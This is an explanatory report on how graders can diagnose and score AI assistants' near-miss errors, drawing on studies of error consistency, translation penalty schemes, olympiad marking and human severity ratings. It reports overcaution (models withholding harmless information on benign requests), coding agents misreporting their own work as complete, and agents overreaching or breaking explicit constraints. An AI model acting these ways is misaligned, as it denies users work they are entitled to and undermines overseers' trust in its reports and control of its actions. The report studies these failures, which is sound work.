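A grader can learn more about output B by giving the assistant further tasks. Suppose the user lives in Newfoundland, where clocks run three and a half hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter. If the assistant chooses 3 p.m. but enters it in the calendar as 3 p.m. UTC, the meeting appears at 11:30 a.m. The assistant might instead have misread "afternoon" as including the late morning. These two errors would produce different results in most of the following tests.

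| Test | If the assistant made the conversion slip | If it misread "afternoon" |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same request 30 times | 11:30 in every run if the fault is permanent, in a few runs if it is occasional | Late-morning times in most runs, even with free slots after noon |
| Ask for "Friday at 2 p.m." instead | The meeting appears at 10:30 a.m. | The meeting appears at 2 p.m. |
| Ask which hours "Friday afternoon" covers | Noon to about 5 p.m. | An answer that includes the late morning |
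| Explain that "afternoon" means after 12 | The error continues at the same rate | The error disappears |

A grader can tell a permanent conversion fault from a misreading by changing the request. A conversion fault affects every clock time the assistant enters, while a misreading of "afternoon" affects only requests that contain the word. Repeating the same request isn't enough, because both produce the same error each time.

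Asking the model to restate the request is the simplest test, but it is easy to overrate. A model that correctly defines "afternoon" may still misapply it, as the models in the potemkin study did with sonnets and Nash equilibria. A wrong restatement is more informative than a right one. The grader should ask in a separate conversation, because an assistant that has just explained what "afternoon" means may book more carefully afterwards.

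Testing whether a clarification fixed an error requires a comparison without the clarification. If the assistant books 11:30, the user replies "I meant after lunch", and the next booking is at 2 p.m., the first error may have been a misreading or a rare slip that would not have recurred anyway. The grader can check by resending the original request without the explanation, in as many new conversations as were tested with it, and comparing the error rates. Corrections from real users offer similar evidence but lack this comparison.

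### Splitting error into bias and variance

Repeating a request also lets a grader measure how consistent the errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard formula from statistics for this:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average output and the correct one, and variance is how widely individual outputs scatter around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the system always errs in the same way and 1 if all the error comes from inconsistency.

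Suppose the user wants the meeting at exactly 3 p.m. and three assistants each receive the request four times. For each assistant, we measure the error in hours on each run, square it, and average the squares over the four runs.

| Assistant | Times booked | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 11:30 a.m. four times | 12.25 | 12.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Occasional | 3 p.m. three times, 11:30 a.m. once | 3.06 | 0.77 | 2.30 | 0.75 |
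| Scattered | 11 a.m., 1 p.m., 5 p.m., 7 p.m. | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 1 |

The occasional assistant is 3.5 hours early in one run out of four, so its average error, or bias, is 0.875 hours and its bias² is 0.77. The scattered assistant never books the right time, but it has no bias because its errors cancel out.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice exams, programming tasks and questions about safety. They collected at least 30 samples per question in most experiments and adapted the formula to each kind of answer. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among attempts at the same question, those with longer-than-usual reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones but less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, while on the hardest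 questions their errors tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

The researchers also averaged several answers from o4-mini. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. Asking several times and combining the answers should therefore help when a near miss comes from an occasional slip, but it will not correct a consistent misreading of the request.

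Some readers objected to the paper's conclusions. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM pointed out that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a tendency to pursue something else, which the paper had linked to misalignment. In the comments, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that they had overstated some implications for alignment. They defended the measurements, especially the link with task length.

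That link may have a simpler cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer choices look plausible than a short one can. The extra inconsistency would then come from the questions and tell us little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors can have at least three causes, each with its own fix.

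RobertM's point about ability matters most for grading. The steady assistant in the table may believe that 11:30 counts as afternoon. Or it may understand the word but be unable to convert time zones, or have a calendar tool that cannot display anything after noon. Each of these would produce pure bias. A grader can rule out some of them by checking whether the assistant can book an afternoon slot under any wording, much as the Codex researchers tested for hidden ability.

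High variance does not prove that an error was a slip either. An assistant could interpret "afternoon" differently from run to run, in which case some of the scattered errors would be misreadings.

### From one correct answer to consistent ones

A system that usually gets a request right has most of what it needs, but users may still see it fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) combined repetition with small changes of wording or content. Their 544 prompts are easy for people and come in families of four closely related tasks. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

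The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. All five solved every family of related prompts at least once, so they seldom lacked the ability entirely.

Some of the fall comes from requiring success on every try. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries will succeed on all four only 89% of the time, so scattered slips could account for much of the difference. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and that concentration suggests a real weakness. Extra reasoning helped much less there than it did on text. The researchers also kept only those starting prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the failure rates do not represent easy tasks in general.

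For output B, one correct booking shows that the assistant can handle "Friday afternoon", but not that it will handle "Tuesday afternoon" or "after lunch on Friday".

### Whether clarification removes the error

If a system fails because it misunderstood what the user wanted, explaining the intent should help more than repeating the request. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CarryOnBench, a benchmark of 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student asking how to impersonate a public figure on social media. For each request, the researchers made a checklist of the harmless information the user needed, averaging 18 items. They ran 5,970 simulated conversations with 14 models.

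The models' first replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist. When the request stated its purpose from the start, coverage rose to between 25.1% and 72.1%. Evidently, the models could have supplied much of the missing information but left it out because they had misjudged the user. When the user explained the purpose later in the conversation, total coverage reached 37.0% to 75.2%, and 13 of the 14 models covered more than when the request stated it from the start.

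That last comparison favors the longer conversations, because each model had four replies on average in which to cover the checklist. The researchers also ran conversations in which the user objected, rephrased the request or just said "I see", without explaining anything. These conversations serve as the control that a clarification test needs. GPT-OSS-120b, for instance, rose from 10.5% to 52.5% with an explanation but only to 15.3% without one. Replies to a user who explained their purpose scored 16.4 percentage points above the model's average, while replies to a user who only pushed back scored 7.1 points below it.

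Not every model recovered well. DeepSeek-V3.1 never quite matched what it had provided when given the purpose from the start. Qwen3-Next-80B reached the highest coverage, but its replies also had the largest increase in harmfulness. GPT-5-mini reached a high total but repeated much of what it had already written.

These results concern excessive caution and come from simulated users. Also, a first reply that covers a tenth of what the user needed is not a near miss. The method would still work for output B, where the missing information is what "afternoon" means to the user. Even with the purpose stated, the best model missed more than a quarter of the checklist, so misunderstanding was not the only cause of the omissions. However, the checklists combined answers from several models, so a good reply might not include every item.

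### Disagreement about the cause of an error

Graders who read a system's reasoning as well as its output have more evidence, but they may still disagree about why the system failed. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined 2,316 attempts by twelve models at mathematics problems in eleven languages. Beesetty was interested in one kind of failure, in which a model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Output B would be an example if the assistant mentioned "afternoon" in its reasoning and then chose 11:30.

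An AI inspector (Claude Sonnet 5) and native speakers of each language judged 179 of the attempts. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.932. On the 142 attempts that the native speakers marked wrong, they agreed only 50.7% of the time about whether this kind of failure had occurred. Chance alone would have produced 45.7% agreement, so kappa was 0.093.

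Beesetty's follow-up tests suggest that reasons for failure are objective enough to grade. A second group of native speakers judged the same attempts independently, and their kappa with the first group was 0.659 on the 121 cases where both gave a definite answer. Beesetty then gave the inspector the instructions that the people had used, which had a narrower definition, an example and a yes-or-no question. The inspector's kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 cases that could be compared, so most of the disagreement had come from its original instructions. However, both groups had seen the same example and might have agreed less without it.

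Another fault in the original procedure was that the program recorded only the first kind of failure it checked for, although the inspector found evidence for several kinds in half of the failures. The share of failures in the noticed-and-dropped category ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order of the checks. A grading sheet that asks for one cause per error could have the same problem if an output contains both a misreading and a slip.

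In one set of problems, the models did the mathematics correctly on a mistranslated question. The English version asked what share of some puppies had spots and stated that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted, which makes the answer 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that these 702 puppies were spotted. The Bengali answers were typically 11%, which is correct for the text the models received. Across the 32 attempts in these two languages, the inspector reported 27 times that a model had noticed a detail and then dropped it, while the two groups of native speakers reported this 4 and 8 times. One reviewer noted, unprompted, that the model had treated the 702 puppies as unspotted because the question never mentioned their spots.

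## How can a near miss be given a score?

Graders can pass or fail the whole output, rate it on an ordered scale, add up penalties for its errors, score several criteria separately, or compare it with another output. The same near miss can score well in one format and badly in another.

### Pass or fail

Pass/fail grading gives a near miss either full credit or none. An assistant that writes "Hi Dayna" gets the same grade as one that moves every meeting on Thursday if any error means failure, or the same grade as one with a perfect output if the grader tolerates small errors. Pass/fail grading suits tasks where an output either works or doesn't, such as a password reset, but it treats all failures as equally bad.

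Models that make errors equally often can differ in how severe those errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions and had AI judges score the severity of each error from 0 to 4. Llama-3.1-8B and Kimi-K2 gave faulty answers at similar rates, 60.7% and 61.5%. But Llama-3.1-8B made errors of severity 3 or higher almost twice as often, about 9,750 per million questions compared with 5,000 for Kimi-K2.

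### Ordered levels

A scale of levels gives a near miss a place of its own. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, used one for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad that ask for a full proof. Their guideline has four levels:

- 7 points (correct): complete and rigorous.
- 6 points (almost): a sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps.
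- 1 point (partial): mostly incorrect, with some relevant results.
- 0 points (incorrect): no substantial progress.

The gap between 6 and 1 means that a nearly correct proof gets almost full marks, while a partly correct one gets very few. One model's geometry proof relied on an intermediate result that was false as stated because it left out a condition. Adding the condition repaired the proof, so the human grader gave it 6. In another case, the model o3 had to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. It tried only functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and gave it as the only solution. The answer is right, but Luong and colleagues say that such a proof would get little or no credit in a competition because it doesn't rule out other kinds of function.

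The score depends on how easily the fault can be fixed, and a visibly wrong statement can be easier to fix than a missing argument. In *Contest Rules FAQs*, Chen describes a score of 6 as a "tiny slip" that the contestant could fix.

Mathematics olympiads have long graded in this polarized way. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) advises the people who write marking schemes for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad. Most schemes there give 5 to 7 points for a problem the student has essentially solved and 0 to 2 for one they have not, so a total score is roughly seven times the number of problems solved. Chen wants to prevent a student who has solved nothing from collecting enough partial marks to overtake someone who has solved a problem. Chen also acknowledges the main argument against this approach, that very low scores discourage students.

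The number assigned to each level matters when scores are averaged. Suppose one assistant produces a correct output and a partial one, and another produces two that are almost correct. If the grader numbers the levels 3, 2, 1 and 0, both assistants total 4. On the IMO-ProofBench scale, which uses 7, 6, 1 and 0, the first totals 8 and the second 12. Consecutive numbers treat the step from "partial" to "almost" as equal to the step from "almost" to "correct", which is wrong when a user can fix an almost correct output in seconds but has to redo a partial one from scratch.

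A four-level scale also loses information. Luong and colleagues let human experts give any whole number from 0 to 7. They calculated that even a perfect grader restricted to 7, 6, 1 and 0 would differ from the experts' scores by 3.9% of the scale on average.

Adding levels does not help if graders can't tell them apart. ERRORQUAKE's scale has nine levels, in steps of half a point. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, the wrong person credited with an event 3, and an invented court case 4. In a pilot with 100 answers, the human rater reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels and seldom used the half-point ones. In a later study, the average scores from three raters were reliable, but reliable averages don't show that each half-point step is meaningful.

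Wang also ranked the models by how quickly their errors became less frequent as severity increased. When the nine levels were merged into seven, the new ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.43, and with five levels it was 0.16. Wang concludes that users of the scale need all nine levels. A more worrying interpretation is that the ranking depends on distinctions that the pilot rater could not reliably make.

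The ERRORQUAKE scale also reserves its top two levels for invented information, so it partly ranks errors by their cause. Wang's finding that fabrications are common among severe errors and absent among mild ones therefore follows partly from how the levels are defined.

### Adding up penalties

The most developed scoring scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), comes from translation, where a text can be slightly wrong in many places at once. It grew out of two EU projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. A grader marks the words that contain an error, assigns the error a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates its severity. The penalties for all the errors are then added together.

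Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM at Google to compare translation systems. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important place. A minor error would be noticeable but would not mislead anyone. Graders can also mark a "neutral" point, such as a word they would not have chosen themselves, which costs nothing. The other penalties are:

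| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |

If a segment (one or more sentences) contains one mistranslation that misleads the reader, two awkward phrases and a misplaced space, its score is 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1, where 0 is perfect. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma", counts as a major error.

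Many versions of MQM have a "critical" level above major. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because the definition of a critical error usually depends on what the translation is for. They were grading news articles with no particular use in mind, so they expected graders to disagree about which major errors were critical. They thought graders could more easily tell real errors from small imperfections. Their reason for dropping the level is weaker for an assistant that handles one person's calendar. The grader knows what the output is for and can define a critical error in advance, for example as one the user cannot undo.

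Freitag and colleagues chose the penalty for a major error by trying values from 1 to 10 and resampling their data to see how stable the ranking of systems was. A penalty of 5 best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. This is a good reason to use 5 when comparing systems, but it does not show that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

Minor errors did little to separate the systems. Across ten sets of Chinese–English translations, average penalties per segment ranged from 2.71 to 5.08 for major errors, while those for minor errors were all between 0.74 and 0.82.

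Freitag and colleagues also had a separate group of professional translators give each segment an overall score from 0 to 6. The two methods mostly ranked the systems in the same order, but their correlation on individual segments was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. Some of that difference may come from using different translators, but the result still suggests that the choice of method matters more for grading a single near miss than for comparing systems over thousands of outputs.

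### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a grader is comparing two versions of a longer message the assistant wrote Dana about the meeting. Output X gives the right time but contains six minor errors, such as clumsy phrases and a repeated word. Output Y is beautifully written but has one major error, giving the time as 4 p.m. when the calendar lists 3 p.m.

| Scoring rule | Output X | Output Y | Which is worse? |
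|---|---|---|---|
| Fail for any error | Fail | Fail | Neither |
| Minor error costs 1, major error costs 5 | 6 | 5 | X |
| Minor error costs 1, major error costs 10 | 6 | 10 | Y |
| Only the gravest error counts | Minor | Major | Y |

The ranking changes when the penalty for a major error exceeds 6, which is within the range Freitag and colleagues tested. They also told graders to mark at most the five worst errors in a segment. If all six of X's errors were in one segment, X would score 5 and tie with Y.

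Most users would probably prefer X, because Dana would arrive at the right time. A penalty of 5 gives the opposite result. Penalties differ widely between the schemes in use. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to MQM scoring, has default penalties of 1, 5 and 25. A translation contract document from the European Parliament uses multipliers of 50 for minor errors, 150 for major errors and 1,500 for errors that make the content unfit for use. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (Qian, Orăsan and colleagues, 2024) uses penalties of 1, 5 and 10 to grade how well translations of Chinese social media posts preserved emotion.

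| Scheme | Minor errors equal to one major error | Minor errors equal to one error at the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier MQM recommendation | 10 | 100 |
| *Preliminary Stage* | 5 | 25 |
| Qian and colleagues | 5 | 10 |
| European Parliament | 3 | 30 |

Output Y is worse than X only under the earlier MQM recommendation, which Freitag and colleagues describe in an appendix. Qian and colleagues tested four sets of weights by comparing rankings from repeated random samples. Their own set did best, with a correlation of 0.27, and the other three scored about 0.05. All four correlations are low, so the test gives little support to any of the sets. Choosing weights is mostly a decision about which errors matter to the user, and a grader should choose them before seeing which system they favor.

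### Length, repetition and shared causes

A long text has more room for errors than a short one, so some schemes divide the total penalty by length. *LQM* (2026), a recent scheme for translation, uses this formula, with penalties of 1, 5 and 25:

score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words)

Scores below 0 count as 0. If the assistant gives Dana the wrong time in a 20-word note, the major error carries a penalty of 5 and the note scores 75. In a 100-word note, the same error leaves a score of 95, although Dana turns up at the wrong time in both cases.

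*ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark for software that extracts the contents of documents, deals with this by applying the full penalty for the first error at each severity level, however long the page is. For most kinds of error, the penalties for later ones are smaller on longer pages. Minor errors can lower the score by at most 15 points out of 100 in total. Under a rule like this, output X could never lose many points for clumsy phrasing. But a message with sixty small errors would also lose at most 15 points, even though hardly anyone would want to send it.

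Adding penalties can overcount when one fault appears several times, because it treats each error as a separate harm. If the assistant writes "Dayna" three times in a note, it has made one mistake about her name, and penalizing it three times seems excessive. W3C's *MQM Terminology* lists an option to count repeated identical errors at a reduced rate, and *ParseBench-2* groups some errors that share a cause, such as a whole table in the wrong decimal format.

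Addition also fails when errors interact. Either 3 p.m. or 4 p.m. on Friday would be an acceptable time for the meeting, but putting one in the calendar and the other in the note to Dana would defeat the purpose. In similar cases, Olympiad graders don't simply add up points. Chen describes two-part problems marked "2 + 2 = 7", where each half is worth 2 points alone but both together are worth 7. Some schemes also deduct only for the worst mistake in an otherwise complete solution. Chen advises stating explicitly how the items on a marking scheme combine.

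### Room for arguable errors

Two severity levels leave little room for faults that are worse than trivial but not misleading, or that only some graders would call faults. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol called RATE with five levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover errors that seriously distort the meaning or mislead the reader. Levels 2 and 3 cover errors that make the text less readable or natural without distorting essential information. Level 1 is for "negligible or arguable errors", such as a suitable word where a better one exists.

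A translation's RATE score is the sum of its errors' severities. To allow comparison with older work, Popov and colleagues also convert levels 4 and 5 to major errors, worth 5 points each, and levels 2 and 3 to minor errors, worth 1 point each. The converted score excludes arguable errors.

Thirteen professional translators applied RATE to English–Russian translations from WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. They graded a total of 3,976 segments from a human translation and the output of seven systems. They marked an average of 4.66 errors per segment, while WMT's graders had marked 0.65. About 7% of the errors were arguable, and these contributed about 2% of the total score.

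The extra levels were probably not the main reason for the difference. RATE's translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's graders. Popov and colleagues had another group grade the same translations with nearly the same two-level method as WMT's. That group took about two and a half minutes per segment and found 3.34 errors. They accept that the choice of graders may matter more than the protocol. Popov and colleagues could not afford to have the same people use every method, so their study does not isolate the effect of the five-level scale.

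The two ways of adding up the same annotations did produce different rankings, just as the weights did for outputs X and Y:

| Translation | Converted score (lower is better) | Sum of severities (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 8.21 | 11.25 |
| Claude 3.5 | 9.27 | 12.56 |
| Human translator | 9.38 | 12.15 |

Claude 3.5 beat the human translator on the converted score, while the human did better on the sum, though not by a statistically significant margin. The rankings likely differ because Claude's Russian was less fluent. Fluency errors tend to be less severe, and they count for more on the sum, where a level 2 error has half the weight of a level 4 error, than on the converted score, where it has a fifth of the weight of any major error.

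Simply adding up severities penalizes grave errors too lightly. Output X would lose at least 12 points for its six minor errors, while output Y would lose at most 5 for its major error. Six arguable errors would also bring a larger penalty than one critical error. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automated grader that adds up severities from 1 to 4 in the same way, though it first discards the mildest consistency errors. A five-level scale is useful for recording what graders see, but the level numbers make poor penalties unless a level 4 error is only twice as bad as a level 2 error.

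### Separate scores for separate criteria

RATE's graders also scored accuracy and fluency separately, from 0 to 100. The human translation came first for fluency with 87.08, and Dubformer, a machine translation system, was second with 84.08. For accuracy, Dubformer came first with 83.65 and the human translation was third with 80.81. Their averages were almost identical, at 83.94 for the human and 83.87 for Dubformer. The averages don't show that a publisher of novels would have good reason to choose the more fluent human translation, and a maker of medical devices the more accurate Dubformer. These translations date from 2024, so machines may since have caught up in fluency.

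For the meeting request, a grader might use five criteria: the right meeting, the right day, an afternoon time, a message to Dana with the new time, and no other changes to the calendar. Output B, which booked 11:30 a.m., and output D, which moved every Thursday meeting, each meet four of the five, so an average would give them the same score. The output with "Hi Dayna" meets all five because none of the criteria mentions spelling. With separate scores, the user can see where a near miss went wrong, but only for faults the grader thought to include. Combining the scores raises the problem of weights again.

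Graders can also give partial credit within a criterion. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) describes a method that divides a long answer into scoring points and records how fully the answer matches each one. No-credit points mostly involved missing key information or irrelevant responses, while half-credit points mostly involved vague or wrong information. Scoring wrong information above missing information seems unsuitable for an assistant that acts for its user. If the note to Dana leaves out the time, she will probably ask, but if it gives the wrong time, she may turn up then. The method also has a second score that may treat wrong information as a serious error.

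### Comparing two outputs

In a pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two outputs without having to decide how many points to deduct for a misspelled name. WMT's official evaluation ranked translations against one another from 2008 to 2016, then switched to rating each one individually in 2017.

The result for a near miss depends on what the grader compares it with. Output B loses to output A, which has the misspelled name, and would probably beat D. Neither result shows whether the user would accept B. If a grader ranks the outputs A, B, C, D, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 pairwise comparisons. These totals are equally spaced even if A is nearly perfect and the other three are useless.

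Comparisons also assume that graders judge by the same layer of intent. If Dana cannot attend at 11:30, a grader judging by the final goal might prefer C to B, while one judging by the wording would prefer B.

### Scoring the four outputs

The next table shows scores for outputs A to D using Google's penalties for minor and major errors (lower is better) and the IMO-ProofBench levels (higher is better), assuming the user had four other meetings on Thursday.

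| Output | Total penalty | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Hi Dayna" | 1 | 6 |
| B. Friday, 11:30 a.m. | 5 | 6 or 1 |
| C. Meeting canceled, call proposed | 10, or 5 if the grader counts one error | 1 |
| D. All Thursday meetings moved | 20, or 5 if the grader counts one error | 1 |

Output B falls between the levels of 6 and 1. Its fault is easy to repair, which suggests a 6, but a user who needed to keep the morning free would probably call the booking a failure. The grader has to decide whether B is a near miss when using the levels, but not when applying the penalty of 5.

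For output D, the total depends on what counts as one error. Google instructs graders to be as specific as possible and to record two mistranslated words as two errors, which suggests a separate penalty for each meeting that the assistant wrongly moved. A grader who groups errors by cause would penalize D once, for reading "meeting" as "meetings", and D would tie with B even though it disrupts four more meetings. Grouping makes sense when repeated errors do no extra harm, as with the misspelled name, but here each wrongly moved meeting inconveniences different people.

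A grader using the levels could score D too high. Luong and colleagues tell their automatic grader to give full marks to a complete, correct proof even if it also contains failed attempts, because discarded work does not detract from the proof. By the same principle, D could get 7, since Dana's meeting did move to Friday afternoon. But an assistant's extra actions change the user's calendar, while extra work on paper does no harm, so a scale borrowed from written answers needs an additional rule for overreach.

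### Whether good work can offset a grave error

When penalties are averaged, good outputs offset bad ones. Suppose two assistants each handle 20 requests. One misspells a name every time, for a penalty of 1 on each request. The other handles 19 requests perfectly but moves a whole day's meetings on the remaining one, for a penalty of 20. Both average 1 point per request.

This is reasonable when the harm from an error is mainly the time the user spends correcting it, as with drafts that the user reads before sending. Twenty small corrections may well take as long as one large one. It is unreasonable when the assistant acts directly and the harm is hard to undo. If an error leads a colleague to cancel a trip, handling 19 other requests correctly does not help that colleague.

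Raising the penalty for serious errors makes it rarer for minor errors to outweigh them, but does not prevent it. At the European Parliament's rates, 31 minor errors still outweigh one that makes a text unfit for use. A grader who thinks no number of minor errors should outweigh a serious one has to cap the total penalty for minor errors, as *ParseBench-2* does, or report the number of serious errors separately from the average.

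## How do people separate harmless near misses from harmful misreadings?

Every scoring scheme requires someone to decide how bad each error is. In experiments where all errors were the same size, people still rated some kinds far more harshly than others, and these were not always the kinds researchers had expected.

### Errors of equal size

In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) took Chinese descriptions of photographs and changed a single character in each. In the description of a man in a yellow shirt playing tennis, for example, the change turned the man into a woman or a boy, the shirt into a coat, or yellow into purple. The researchers chose clear-cut changes, such as red to blue rather than red to orange, so that no error would be borderline.

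Twenty-five university students rated the quality of 64 such descriptions on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that an AI system had written the descriptions, but not that every one contained an error. The students saw the photograph for half of the items and a correct description for the other half.

The experiment updated one from *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues, 2020), in which 61 volunteers rated 28 descriptions online, with the same four kinds of one-character error. They saw the photograph and the correct description together. The table gives the average ratings, where a lower number means that people thought the error was worse. The 2025 figures come from the researchers' statistical model.

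| Error | 2020: photograph and correct text | 2025: photograph only | 2025: correct text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (man to woman) | 41.0 | 25.2 | 25.7 |
| Clothing color (yellow to purple) | 36.5 | 32.7 | 38.5 |
| Age (man to boy) | 50.6 | 52.8 | 50.9 |
| Clothing type (shirt to coat) | 45.9 | 53.4 | 59.3 |

Both groups thought that gender and color errors were worse than age errors, and that the wrong color was worse than the wrong garment. The volunteers rated color errors worst, while the students rated gender errors worst, though the volunteers' gap between the two could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because their students worked in a laboratory and did not see the correct description alongside the photograph. Heracleous (2022), in *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, repeated the experiment with English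 speakers and again found that ratings depended on the kind of error.

van Miltenburg and colleagues had predicted that errors about people would be worse than errors about clothing, and that the wrong garment would be worse than the wrong color. Neither prediction held. They then proposed that an error can seem severe for two separate reasons. A purple shirt that should be yellow is obvious at a glance, while a wrong gender may be harder to spot but matters socially.

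The later results only partly fit this explanation. The students also judged gender errors quickly, so those errors were apparently not hard to spot. They also rated color errors 12 points below age errors when they compared two sentences without a picture. Seeing the photograph did lower the ratings for color and clothing type by about 6 points, but it barely changed those for age and gender. A grader who sees the calendar may likewise judge output B, the 11:30 a.m. booking, more harshly than one who reads a summary of what the assistant did.

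These averages are a poor guide to any single rating. In the 2020 experiment, the ratings for each kind of error had a standard deviation of 21 to 25 points, while the averages for the four kinds were at most 14 points apart. Changing an adult to a child lowered the rating by 9 points more than changing a child to an adult. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think this may be because each description began with a polite counting word that sounds odd when applied to a child.

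Sun and colleagues also gave the descriptions to four AI models. All four rated gender errors worst, as people did. But GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models rated color errors about as leniently as age errors, whereas people saw a large difference between the two. ByteDance's Doubao came closest to the human ranking but separated the kinds of error less clearly. GPT-4o also scored the same errors 28 to 34 points higher when it compared two sentences than when it saw the photograph, while people's ratings changed by 6 points or less between the two formats. The researchers suggest that the models have learned social norms about gender but lack the human brain's specialized processing of color. The experiment did not test that explanation, and all four models are now old.

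The raters in both experiments judged the descriptions' general quality, without using them for a particular task. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expect the severity of an error to change with the task. In their example, a blind person photographs some medicines and asks which is which. Getting the color of a box wrong could then matter much more than getting a person's age wrong.

### Professional work that lost to a human's

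In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge errors by what would happen if someone used the work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations created from their own jobs. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the relevant occupation compared work by AI models with work by a human professional, without knowing which was which.

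The researchers took the cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how bad GPT-5's version was. The experts could choose one of four answers:

- **Catastrophic:** harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it, such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud.
- **Bad:** not fit for use, but not offensive or dangerous, such as an irrelevant or incoherent answer.
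- **Acceptable but subpar:** usable, though the human's version was stronger, for instance because it had more helpful detail.
- **Model better:** the expert disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

The most common rating of the losing work was "acceptable but subpar", at roughly 48%. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", and the other 23% reversed the first grader's decision. Excluding the reversals, about 38% of ratings judged the work unfit for use. Most of the losses were therefore near misses or not misses at all, which a simple count of losses would not have shown.

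The share of reversals is in line with how often GDPval's experts disagreed overall. Agreement between two experts on whether the model's or the human's version was better averaged 71%. GDPval scored each pair of experts 1 if they gave the same verdict, 0.5 if only one called a tie, and 0 if they picked opposite sides. Choosing a side by coin toss would average 50%. The 71% figure covers only preference, so it does not show that experts agree on severity.

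The levels also leave a gap between "bad" and "acceptable". The examples of "bad" work are all gross failures, while the only flaw in "acceptable" work is that it is less detailed than it could be. A well-written budget with one wrong total fits neither description. Output B doesn't either, because it is coherent and relevant but puts the meeting in the wrong half of the day. An expert could reasonably call it acceptable because the user can fix it, or bad because the user cannot use it as it stands.

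In a separate test, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The main results are therefore incomplete evidence about misreadings, since experts rated 89% of the original prompts as well specified. GPT-5 is also several generations old, so the shares are better evidence of how professionals grade failures than of what current models get wrong.

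### What developers objected to

Users often leave out the kind of detail that GDPval's prompts supplied, and such omissions led to some of the errors in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. The sessions took place between September 2024 and April 2026 and came from logs that developers had made public. Some used agents built into a code editor, and others used command-line agents, which tend to work more independently.

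An AI model, GPT-5.4, read each session and listed the episodes in which something went wrong, counting only those where the developer visibly objected or corrected the agent. The model then checked its own list and kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. In 42% of the discarded episodes, it had mostly criticized something the developer had not complained about. In the rest, it had relied on information missing from the log, such as the contents of a file. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

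In the first pass, the grader applied its own standards and counted unrequested initiative as an error, even where the developer seemed content with it. Relying on the developer's objections avoids this problem but misses errors that nobody noticed.

The researchers sorted the episodes into seven forms. An episode could have more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form of error | Share | Example |
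|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27% | Built infinite scrolling when asked for pagination |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Declared a feature complete, though it failed at once because of a missing database column |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
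| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code |
| Overreached | 10% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was in landscape |
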